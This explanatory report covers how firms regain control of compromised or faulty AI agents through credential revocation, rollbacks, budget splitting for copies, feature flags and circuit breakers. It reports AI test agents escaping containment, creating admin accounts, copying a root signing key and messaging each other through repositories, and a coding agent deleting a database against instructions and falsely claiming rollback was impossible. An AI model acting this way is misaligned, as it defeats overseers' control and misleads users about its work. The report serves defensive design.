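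Staff kept working in both systems, so the two sets of records no longer matched. Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile its data before synchronisation could resume. The AI agents that researched contacts and personalised emails kept running on Salesforce data that was up to ten days old, which was probably tolerable for sales emails. Data that old would be much less tolerable for the invoice agent, which might pay a bill that staff had already settled.

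Salesforce's second step seems reasonable, even though it left records stale for ten days. Salesforce took it on the same day that Larsen and colleagues reported the theft of further tokens, when nobody had yet confirmed that the attackers had stayed out of the main platform. With hindsight the step looks too broad, because the security firm Mandiant later found nothing beyond limited reconnaissance in the main platform's environment.

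Drift took longer to recover. Salesloft took it offline on 5 September, which removed the chatbots from customers' websites. Salesloft brought it back on 16 September, but some of its connections to other services still had to be restored. When Salesforce restored the other integrations, it left Drift disabled until further notice, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Revoking one type of credential

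Responders often revoke more than they need to because their tools can't revoke credentials selectively. On GitHub, where developers store and share code, an administrator's emergency revocation used to revoke all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes an August 2026 change that lets administrators choose which types to revoke. They can now, for example, revoke all of one user's personal access tokens and leave her SSH keys, another kind of login credential, in place.

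The administrator can delete the credentials or only withdraw their authorisation under the company's single sign-on. Credentials that lose authorisation still exist, but they no longer give access to the company's resources. GitHub records both actions in an audit log and emails the affected users.

Bulk revocation by type helps if a developer and her agent use different types of credential, because an administrator can then stop the agent while she continues to work. If both use personal access tokens, it removes hers as well. The administrator also has to know which type the attacker has, and after the Drift theft it took more than a week to establish how far the theft went. If the administrator is unsure, it's safer to revoke every type first and restore the trusted ones later.

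### How Hugging Face and OpenAI replaced credentials

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The two companies began their recoveries separately, and at first neither knew the other was dealing with the same intrusion.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected any customer data.

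Hugging Face had to know which credentials the intruder had accessed before it could decide which ones to replace. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Any firm that plans to use AI in a recovery should test in advance whether the model will process such material.

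OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its research systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, in the first hours of 20 July its staff ended six of the agents' workloads, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Replacing the company's own passwords would not have removed those accounts.

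Removing the accounts was not enough either, because the agents had copied the key that an internal software server used to sign its access tokens. Anyone with that key could make new administrator tokens, so for recovery purposes it was a root key. OpenAI therefore began to rebuild the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. It also blocked the research environment's access to the software server and later removed the server from that environment.

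The agents had stored files in an outside account, and OpenAI preserved these files before removing them from public view. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, which helped the companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, it would have destroyed the best list of credentials that Hugging Face still needed to check.

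The models took longer to account for. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down and had locked away the model files, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version that had seen little use. Staff can miss a copy in a first inventory, even at the company that made the model.

### Should a compromised agent get its old identity back?

Once the firm regains control, it has to decide whether the repaired invoice agent should keep its old name and address. Suppliers know that address, some have approved it as a sender, and their own agents may recognise the invoice agent's signature. With a new identity, the firm would have to set all this up again, and payments might be late in the meantime.

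The argument for giving a compromised agent a new identity is that the firm may not know what the attacker copied or changed. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that agents, unlike people, can be copied and run at machine speed. They also warn that someone could register a valid identity, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap the model behind it. A supplier that checks only the signature would not notice the swap. After a compromise, the firm has a similar problem with its own agent, because a new key proves who controls the identity but not whether the software using it has been altered.

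Ramil and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to its keys, a responsible person, a hash of its model and a record of its normal behaviour. The hash and the record could show that the firm has restored the right model. They would be less useful for detecting a false instruction that an attacker had planted in the agent's memory, because it might change only one payment in a thousand. They also could not show whether a copy exists elsewhere, because a faithful copy would have the same hash and behave the same way.

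Whether the firm keeps the agent's identity should depend on what the attacker reached. If the attacker had only the session key, the firm can replace that key and keep the identity. If the attacker had the root key or could write to the agent's memory, the firm should restore the agent from a version that predates the intrusion and give it a new identity. When the firm can't tell which happened, it should assume the worse case, since late payments cost less than a second theft.

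An attacker can exploit the move to a new identity. A message asking suppliers to update their records with a new address looks just like a common fraud, and a thief with the old key could sign one too. The firm should confirm the change through a channel the agent never used, such as a phone call from an employee the supplier already knows. It should also state publicly which old identity the new one replaces. Otherwise, the operator of a badly behaved agent could claim it was compromised and return with a clean record.

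A firm loses much less by replacing an agent's identity if the reputation belongs to the firm and not to the agent. This is the practical value of what Zhang and Xu call preserving identity. If suppliers have approved the firm and treat the agent as its replaceable representative, the firm only has to name a new one. Its staff should still take control of the old mailbox and keep it open, because some suppliers will go on sending invoices there for months.

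## Can forking or rolling back restore control?

A rollback returns software or data to an earlier recorded state, as when a firm restores its invoice agent from a version saved before an intrusion. A fork splits one history, program or agent into two that continue separately. People have forked a shared ledger to reverse a theft, and a firm forks an agent when it copies the agent to share out work. These operations can give an owner back a balance, a database or a working program, but they don't recall money or messages that have already left the system. A copied or restored agent may also end up with more authority than anyone meant to grant.

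### How Ethereum reversed a theft

The best-known fork to recover money took place in 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep identical copies of. The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, had raised ether worth more than $150 million, according to Bitcoin Magazine.

Investors could leave by splitting off a "child DAO", a separate fund of the same kind, and taking a share of the ether with them. On 17 June 2016 an attacker called this split function and made it call itself again before the first call had finished. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that this let the attacker collect ether many times in a single transaction. Fortune (2016) printed a letter attributed to the attacker that claimed 3,641,694 ETH. WithSecure Labs (2016) valued the loss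 at about $53 million, while Reason (2016) put it at nearly $80 million before the news pushed down the price.

The attacker couldn't spend the ether yet, because The DAO's program blocked withdrawals from a new child DAO for about 27 days. SiliconANGLE (2016) described this as a precaution against rapid withdrawals. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund, originally worth around $100 million, out of the attacker's reach. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported this on 28 June, along with a plan to freeze the stolen ether two days later through a soft fork. Miners, who add new entries to the ledger, would refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. But ForkLog reported that someone had found a vulnerability in this plan, and the freeze never took effect.

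The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the ledger's rules that older software doesn't accept. Wilcke (2016) published the specification on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*. It listed the accounts of The DAO and its child DAOs. At block 1,920,000, every computer that adopted the change would move all the ether in those accounts into a withdrawal contract, where investors could then exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ETH.

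The fork took place on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ETH, most of it from the friendly hackers' account, and that roughly 85% of miners followed the new rules. The contract had already returned about 4.5 million ETH when Buterin wrote. The fork left every earlier transaction in place, including payments other people had made since 17 June, and added one transfer that the normal rules would have forbidden. It was therefore not a full rollback, as some reports called it.

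A minority kept running the old rules, and their ledger continued as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen ether. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) announced on 26 July that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the system's development, was putting its resources into the forked ledger and did not oppose Ethereum Classic.

### The case for and against the fork

Supporters could point out that the investors had no other recourse because, as Fortune (2016) noted that September, no controlling authority could simply return the money. The ether was also still in known accounts, so the fork could take it back without changing anyone else's balance.

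The attacker argued in a letter that the ether was rightfully taken because the program's code allowed the split. Many people with no sympathy for the attacker partly agreed. They had chosen Ethereum because nobody could override its programs, and once developers had altered the ledger, they might face pressure to alter it again. Critics also saw conflicts of interest. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd objected to pressure from Ethereum's own developers and wanted ether holders to decide.

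The objection about who decided seems stronger than the one about code. Wilcke wrote that no single body, including the foundation, could make the decision, and that a community vote would set the default in Geth, a widely used Ethereum program. But many users never change a default, so the voters probably decided for people who didn't vote. In the fork's favour, dissenters could turn off the change and keep the old ledger, a choice a bank's customers don't have when the bank reverses a payment.

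Few other assets could be recovered this way. The ether existed only as entries in one shared ledger, a delay kept it from being moved for weeks, and the loss was large enough to persuade most miners to change their software. AIXBT's 55 ETH went straight to someone else's wallet, and nobody was likely to fork Ethereum over $100,000. The invoice agent's duplicate payment would be even harder to recover this way, because the firm's bank and the supplier's bank keep separate ledgers and neither would rewrite its ledger at the firm's request.

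### What happens to a spending cap when an agent is copied

After the fork, Buterin warned people who used the old ledger about replay attacks. Both ledgers accepted the same signatures, so anyone could take a payment signed for one and submit it to the other. Copying an agent creates a similar problem. If the firm runs two copies of the invoice agent and each inherits the cap of $200,000 a day, together they can spend $400,000 a day, or $600,000 if the original keeps running.

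Agents that rewrite their own code make such copies routinely, because they try out several modified versions and keep the best. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, call each version or copy a generation. In their design, a ledger that the agents can't change records what each generation may do and how much it has spent. When an agent forks, its copies must divide what is left:

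sum of the copies' budgets ≤ original's budget − amount already spent

If the invoice agent has spent $50,000 of its $200,000 daily cap by noon, its two copies can share at most $150,000 for the rest of the day, perhaps $100,000 for one and $50,000 for the other. The ledger activates the copies and disables the original in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave all three agents able to pay suppliers, or none. Zhu and Wang's budgets cover the whole life of a grant and don't renew, so for a daily cap the firm would need another rule that the copies' caps add up to $200,000 on every later day.

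Permissions must also be divided. Suppose one copy is allowed to read confidential contracts and the other is allowed to email suppliers. Neither can leak a contract alone, but the first could pass the text to the second. Zhu and Wang's model therefore defines a permission as a complete action, including the data, its source, its destination and its purpose. The ledger would block an email containing contract terms unless someone had authorised that whole action. Their prototype is stricter and never lets two active copies hold the same permission. For both copies to pay suppliers, the firm would have to split the permission, for example into domestic and foreign payments.

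Each generation's record also lists all its ancestors. If the firm revokes an ancestor's authority, the ledger rejects the next action of every descendant, even one that was offline at the time and received no notice. Merely disabling the original during a fork lets the copies keep acting.

### Why a restored version needs a new grant

Suppose the firm saves a copy of the invoice agent at 09:00. By 14:00 the agent has spent $150,000, and the firm has withdrawn the agent's permission to pay new suppliers without approval. At 15:00 the agent starts making mistakes, and the firm restores the morning's version. If restoring the files also restores the agent's authority, it again has $200,000 to spend and can pay new suppliers without approval. Its spending for the day could reach $350,000.

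Zhu and Wang avoid this by treating the restored version as a new generation, even if every byte matches the old one. It gets a new number and replaces the current version, so it can receive no more than the remaining $50,000 and none of the permissions that the current version has lost. It also needs new approval from a party that the agent's side doesn't control. This lets the firm reuse the old code quickly without restoring the authority it once had.

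*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger with an AI coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent made a payment, crashed, and restarted from a checkpoint saved just before the payment. It then paid again under a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check missed it. Ordinary software would normally resend the same request, but a language model writes a slightly different one. A dishonest supplier whose service the agent uses could exploit this by making that service crash the agent after each payment.

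The same researchers restored an agent to a point before it had used a single-use approval, so it held the approval again. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it a second time, while one that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. The tests show that the bank or another service outside the agent should keep the record of spent money and used approvals, because a record in the agent's own files would go back to 09:00 with everything else. They were small tests with one model, so they don't show how often such repeats happen in practice.

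### How far the tests of these rules go

Zhu and Wang tested their ledger on 32 cases, each with a decision registered in advance (14 to allow and 18 to refuse). They sent each case to the ledger both as a direct call and as a message, and all 64 replays matched the registered decisions. They also compared simplified versions of other rules on the same cases.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
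|---|---|
| Accept actions while the agent's session stays open | 14 |
| Refuse any agent whose files have changed | 18 |
| Revoke along the delegation chain | 23 |
| Check each new version separately against its parent's limits | 29 |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 |

The separate check scores nearly perfectly because 24 of the 32 cases involve a change to a single agent, where it works well. One of its three errors was the case where two copies each received the parent's full limits. A firm that frequently copies its agents would encounter that error much more often than the table suggests.

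The researchers also interrupted the handover from one version to the next at 16 points. After every restart, exactly one of the two versions was active. In a further test, they connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents. It accepted one modified descendant from each and refused the old version's next action. This trial was limited because, for one of the systems, the researchers made the change themselves instead of running its full process of self-modification.

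These results assume that every action passes through the service that checks the ledger, the same condition that Khan's gate depends on. If both copies of the invoice agent have the password to a supplier's website and the website doesn't check the ledger, both can place orders there. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends a command, so a real deployment would have to add that check.

### What Replit's rollback recovered

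Rolling back data is often the easiest kind of recovery, but someone has to try it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it not to change anything. It then said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

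Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. In a later post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had been wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which probably means that he ran the rollback himself. His post is better evidence than the accounts that still get this wrong. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* describes him as unable to roll back, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss.

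He could have checked the agent's claim against Replit's documentation. The Stack points out that the documentation already said a rollback covers database changes. The documentation also said that a rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Replit later separated test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

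An agent that has lost track of what it did can't be relied on to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked and moved each file to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need tools, and sometimes people, outside the agent.

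Restoring a database can also cause new errors. If the invented firm restored its accounting system at 15:00 to its 09:00 state, every invoice paid between those times would show as unpaid. The restore would not reverse the bank payments, so the invoice agent could pay those suppliers twice. The firm should keep the agent disabled until staff have compared the restored accounts with the bank's list of payments and re-entered their own lost work.

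### Systems that let agents undo their actions

Some researchers build an undo function into the agent's tools. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before attempting a repair, the system records the current state and a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score has risen, the system reverses the commands from last to first. In one example, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

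This works only if every command has an inverse, so the system refuses or replaces any command that doesn't have one. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup instead. It also lets only one agent make changes at a time, because another agent's changes could get mixed up with those it has to reverse.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with the language model GPT-4o on 13 simulated faults. To measure what the undo contributed, they also ran it without the undo and without any second attempt.

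| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying barely helped unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. STRATUS repaired half of a second set of 18 faults, but in eight of those problems it benefited from a quirk of the simulation that let it remove the fault by restarting a component. Restarting may not fix a real fault such as a wrong setting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, therefore classifies the results as benchmark evidence.

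The guarantee that a repair never makes things worse applies only once the repair has finished or the system has undone it. While the score is at 30, customers may be unable to use the service, and undoing the repair can't reverse that downtime. Chen and colleagues also accept that a perfect undo remains difficult when a command affects an outside system.

An agent that acts on outside systems may not know whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53.3% of all runs that used that method.

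Giving each request a fixed key fully solved the problem for three services that could recognise a repeated key, including one for wire transfers, but didn't help with services that ignored the key. A journal kept on the agent's side barely helped either, because it couldn't show whether the other side had acted. Its recovery rate was 43.9%, compared with 42.8% for plain retries. So before the invoice agent retries or reverses a payment, it should ask the bank whether the payment exists.

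Another approach is to hold back irreversible actions until a separate confirmation step, as *Atomix* (2026) does. In a test with deliberate faults, 90% of its runs ended cleanly, compared with 80% for a method that compensates afterwards and 73% for one that restarts from a checkpoint. An older method that reserves first and confirms later reached 93%, a difference of one run in 30, so the test supports holding actions back in general more than Atomix in particular.

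Undoing an agent's work is harder when agents share a system. Zheng and colleagues list a complaint from users of Cursor, a coding tool, that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every change with the task that caused it, so that software can reverse one task without affecting the others. It notes that nobody has yet studied this across the mix of files, databases and web services that a single agent may use.

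### Actions with no inverse

Sah and colleagues classify actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An action's category often depends on what the firm prepared beforehand, as these examples for the invoice agent show.

| Action | Can the firm reverse it? | What the firm needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's record | Yes | A saved earlier version |
| Deleting a file | Only from a copy | A backup that the agent can't delete |
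| Paying a supplier | No, but a refund can offset it | A way to claim the money back |
| Revealing a password | No, but a new password makes the old one useless | A list of where the password works |
| Sending a confidential contract | No, once someone has read it | A check before sending |

STRATUS can refuse actions that can't be undone, but the firm can't apply that rule to an agent whose job is to pay suppliers. The firm can instead rely on a delay, such as the wait before the nightly payment run, if the bank accepts cancellations until then. A delay also made the stolen ether recoverable while it sat in the child DAO. But a supplier who needs the money today has to wait too.

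## How do feature flags and circuit breakers remove an AI function from a running service?

If only the invoice agent's payments are going wrong, the firm doesn't need to restore an older version of the whole agent. It can turn off the payments and let the agent go on reading mail and posting entries. A feature flag makes this possible. It is a setting that turns a function on or off in running software without a new release, and usually a person changes it. A circuit breaker works automatically and stops calls to a component once its failures pass a threshold. (In research on language models, "circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated training method.)

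### How running software reads a flag

A flag controls a branch in the program. Just before the invoice agent's software pays a supplier, it checks a flag such as "agent payments enabled". If the flag is on, the software sends the payment, and if it is off, the software puts the invoice in a queue for staff.

The software usually keeps a copy of the flag rules in memory, because asking a flag server before every action would be slow. It refreshes the copy at intervals or when the server sends a change. If it refreshes every 30 seconds, the agent could make up to 150 more calls after a clerk turns the flag off. *The AI Kill Switch you actually need* (Casalboni, 2026) gives privacy as another reason to evaluate flags locally, since users' data stays on the firm's own systems. Casalboni works for Unleash, which sells flag software.

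A flag can also turn a function on for a growing share of users. The software combines the flag's name with a fixed identifier, such as the supplier's ID, and computes a hash of the two. It converts the hash into a number from 0 to 99 and turns the function on if that number is below the current percentage. If a supplier's number is 12, staff pay that supplier by hand while the flag is at 5%, and the agent takes over when the firm raises it to 20%. Each supplier's number stays the same, so the agent keeps the suppliers it already had as the percentage rises. If the software drew a random number for each invoice, one supplier's invoices would go back and forth between staff and the agent, and a duplicate would be harder to spot.

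At 5%, the agent would pay about 20 of the 400 daily invoices. A fault that affects one invoice in a hundred would then appear on fewer than one day in five, so the firm should stay at each percentage for a week or more.

When the flag server is unreachable, the software keeps using its last copy of the flags. A program that has just restarted has no copy, so it uses a default value written into its code. That default should stop agent payments, because a late payment does less harm than one that goes through after the firm has tried to stop it. The flag's name matters because many programs treat a missing value as "false", which stops payments if the flag is called "agent payments enabled" but allows them if it is called "agent payments disabled".

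The stored copy, like a stored answer about a token, needs an age limit, after which the software switches to the default. Otherwise a server that loses contact just before the clerk turns payments off could keep paying suppliers all day.

### Which parts of an agent need their own flag

Developers often launch a function behind a flag and delete the flag once every user has the function. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed* argues that deleting the flag is a mistake for AI functions, because the provider can change the model without any change to the firm's code. It recommends a temporary flag for the launch and a separate, permanent kill switch. One of its example flag names ends in "disable", so the function might keep running if the flag's value is missing.

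With a single switch for the whole agent, the firm would have to turn off the mailbox and accounting entries whenever payments fail. It can avoid this by using separate flags for the parts that are likely to fail independently.

| Part | What the flag controls | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version of the model the agent uses | Go back to last month's version |
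| Instructions | Which saved text the model receives | Withdraw a new rule about early-payment discounts |
| Each tool | Whether the agent can call it | Turn off payments and keep the mailbox |
| Each permission | What the agent may do with a tool | Pay existing suppliers but no new ones |
| Memory | Whether the agent reads old notes or saves new ones | Ignore notes that an attacker may have planted |

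The firm can go back to an earlier model only while the provider still offers it, and providers usually retire a model after 12 to 18 months, according to tianpan.co. The parts also affect each other, so instructions written for the new model may work badly with the old one. Five flags with two settings each allow 32 combinations, which is too many to test thoroughly, so the firm should choose a few that staff may use in an emergency and test those. It should also record the flag settings with every posting so that, if errors begin, staff can see which setting changed.

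Turning off a permission with a flag does not revoke it, so the firm may still have to cancel the agent's payment key at the bank.

### A flag stops only code that reads it

A flag stops only code that checks it. If the nightly payment run is a separate program and its developer never added that check, it will pay suppliers whatever the flag's value. The flag also won't stop a sub-agent that calls the bank directly or an attacker who uses the payment key from his own computer. Nor will it stop payments already waiting at the bank, because the software checks the flag before sending them.

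Even a company that sells flags accepts that a flag works only where developers have put a lookup. OpenAI owned the flag company Statsig when its agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and Casalboni writes that a flag would not have stopped them. The agents used an unknown weakness in software that OpenAI's developers had not thought of as an exit, so nobody had put a lookup there.

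The firm should therefore put the flag lookup in the gate that every payment has to pass, where it can block payments, and not only in the agent's own program. The firm also has to keep the agent from changing the flag, because an agent that can edit the firm's settings could turn payments back on, perhaps just to finish a task.

### The reused flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it reused an old flag for a new purpose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

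Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg.

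A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed one, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

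Staff had no quick way to stop this. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made the problem worse by restoring Power Peg there too. A rollback is unsafe when the earlier version contains the fault, as it did here. Knight also had no written rule on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers went on looking for the cause while the router kept trading. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over those 45 minutes.

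Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). A second technician's check probably could have prevented the loss, as the order suggests, but the reused flag made missing one server so dangerous. If the new code had used a new flag name, it would not have triggered Power Peg on the eighth server.

### How a circuit breaker works

Knight's router kept trading because no automatic limit was connected to it. A circuit breaker provides such a limit. The name comes from electrical engineering, where current flows only through a closed circuit, so the breaker's "open" and "closed" states mean the opposite of what everyday usage suggests.

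- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every call at once, without trying the component.
- **Half-open:** after a wait, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If one fails, it opens again and the wait starts over.

For the invoice agent, the firm sets the breaker to open when more than 20 of the last 200 postings (10%) fail reconciliation, which compares each entry with the purchase order, the delivery record and the payment. Fifteen minutes after opening, the breaker lets the agent try five postings, and a clerk reviews each one before it takes effect.

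The breaker opens sooner when the fault is worse. Suppose 1% of postings normally fail, the agent makes one posting per invoice, and the 400 invoices arrive evenly over an eight-hour day. The table shows when the expected number of failures passes 20.

| Failure rate after the fault begins | Postings until the breaker opens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 23 minutes |
| 30% | 63 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
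| 12% | 164 | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| 5% | Rarely opens | – |

The last row is the most worrying for the firm because a fault that spoils 5% of postings would produce about 20 wrong entries a day, and the breaker would normally stay closed. A lower threshold would catch the fault but would occasionally stop a healthy agent by chance. The firm could add a second breaker that opens when the value of disputed entries passes, say, $20,000. This would catch a few large errors that hardly affect the percentage.

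Five trial postings are enough to detect a complete failure but not a partial one. If the agent gets 30% of its postings wrong, all five will be right about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If it gets 12% wrong, it will pass more than half the time. With 30 trial postings, the same agent would pass only about 2% of the time, but a clerk would have to review all 30.

The chance of a lucky pass also grows with each trial. An agent with a 30% failure rate would have about a 77% chance of passing at least one of eight trials, which take little more than two hours with 15-minute waits. Waiting makes sense when the cause is an overloaded server, which may recover without help, but it won't fix a changed model or a false instruction in the agent's memory. After the second failed trial, the firm should require a person to close the breaker.

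When the breaker closes, it should also clear its record of old postings. Otherwise the same 21 failures would still be among the last 200, and the breaker would open again immediately.

### Why a successful call may be a wrong answer

Most software breakers count technical failures, such as error messages and calls that take too long. This works for a crashed database but misses the typical error of an AI system. If the agent enters a $4,000 invoice as $40,000, the accounting system accepts the number and reports success. The breaker would stay closed, allowing further calls, even if every entry were wrong.

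Knight's router had the same weakness, although it used no AI. The market accepted and executed its orders, so each one looked like a success. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were already complete, but did not send this information to the router. According to the SEC, Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

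An AI function therefore needs a quality signal, a measure of whether its answers are right. For the invoice agent, signals include reconciliation, the share of entries that staff correct, complaints from suppliers, and the number of payments with the same supplier and amount. The signal has to come from records that the agent can't alter. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check, because it may well misread the invoice in the same way.

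The signal also has to reach the breaker soon enough. If the firm reconciled entries only overnight, the agent could make 400 wrong postings before the breaker counted the first failure. During the day, the breaker could use a comparison with the purchase order, which can run within seconds of each posting. It could add the results of the slower comparison with the bank statement the next morning.

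A person or an automated system also has to act on the signal. From about 8:01 on the morning of Knight's loss, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

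### Does a known threshold speed up the rush towards it?

Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. These have a problem that a simple software breaker doesn't, because traders know the threshold and may act before the market reaches it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced such a rule at the start of 2016. A rise or fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day (BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, 2016). The index hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. After the 15-minute halt, the fall grew from 5% to 7% in about six minutes, according to a UBS analysis published by cnyes (2016). The regulator defended the rule the next day, saying that the halt had given investors some time to cool off, in a statement printed in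 Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016).

On 7 January the index reached the 5% limit at about 9:42. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and this time the index reached 7% in about two minutes. Tang (2016) attributes the rush to investors' fear that they would soon be unable to sell. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said that the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Kankanews (2016) reports that the spokesman named the magnet effect as one of the reasons.

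The limits were also very tight for such a volatile market. The rule would have halted trading 20 times in the last quarter of 2015, by one count in the Jamaica Gleaner's *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016).

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices swing more widely as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and the paper found support for this in market data. MIT Sloan adds that a breaker generally lowers prices overall in the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied individual stocks with their own price ceilings. By one measure, the pull towards a ceiling was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a market-wide halt, but the data came from only a small group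 of stocks. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the two halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

Evidence against the effect comes mainly from the United States, where trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. The 7% threshold triggered halts four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to trade. Both groups represent exchanges that run such rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just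 after trading resumed, but concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

Some Chinese evidence is similar. *从我国股市磁吸效应看熔断机制的适用性*, a study of 2015 stock prices in Shanghai and Shenzhen, did not confirm a magnet effect from the limits on single stocks, although a falling index strengthened the pull toward those limits.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the rules were different. China's second limit was only 2 percentage points beyond its first, so investors who returned after the halt knew that the market might close within minutes. The first two American limits are 6 points apart, and the index did not reach the second, at 13%, on any of the four days. It is also hard to tell how fast prices would have fallen without a threshold. A known threshold probably does speed up the rush to sell when the next halt is close and would trap sellers. Four halts in one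 month are too few to show that the American design generally avoids this.

If purchasing staff can see that the failure rate has reached 9%, they may push their urgent invoices through before the breaker opens, when the agent is least reliable. They would have less reason to hurry if they knew that a clerk would pay urgent bills during a halt. It might also help to open the breaker when the failure rate rises quickly, whatever its level. Similarly, in the model of trading halts in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the pull toward the threshold is weaker when a halt depends on how widely prices swing rather than on their level.

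### Test the switch before an emergency

A kill switch is itself software and can contain faults. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, encountered such a fault on 5 December 2025 while changing its network to protect customers from a newly published security weakness. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, which triggered the fault (Cloudflare, 2025).

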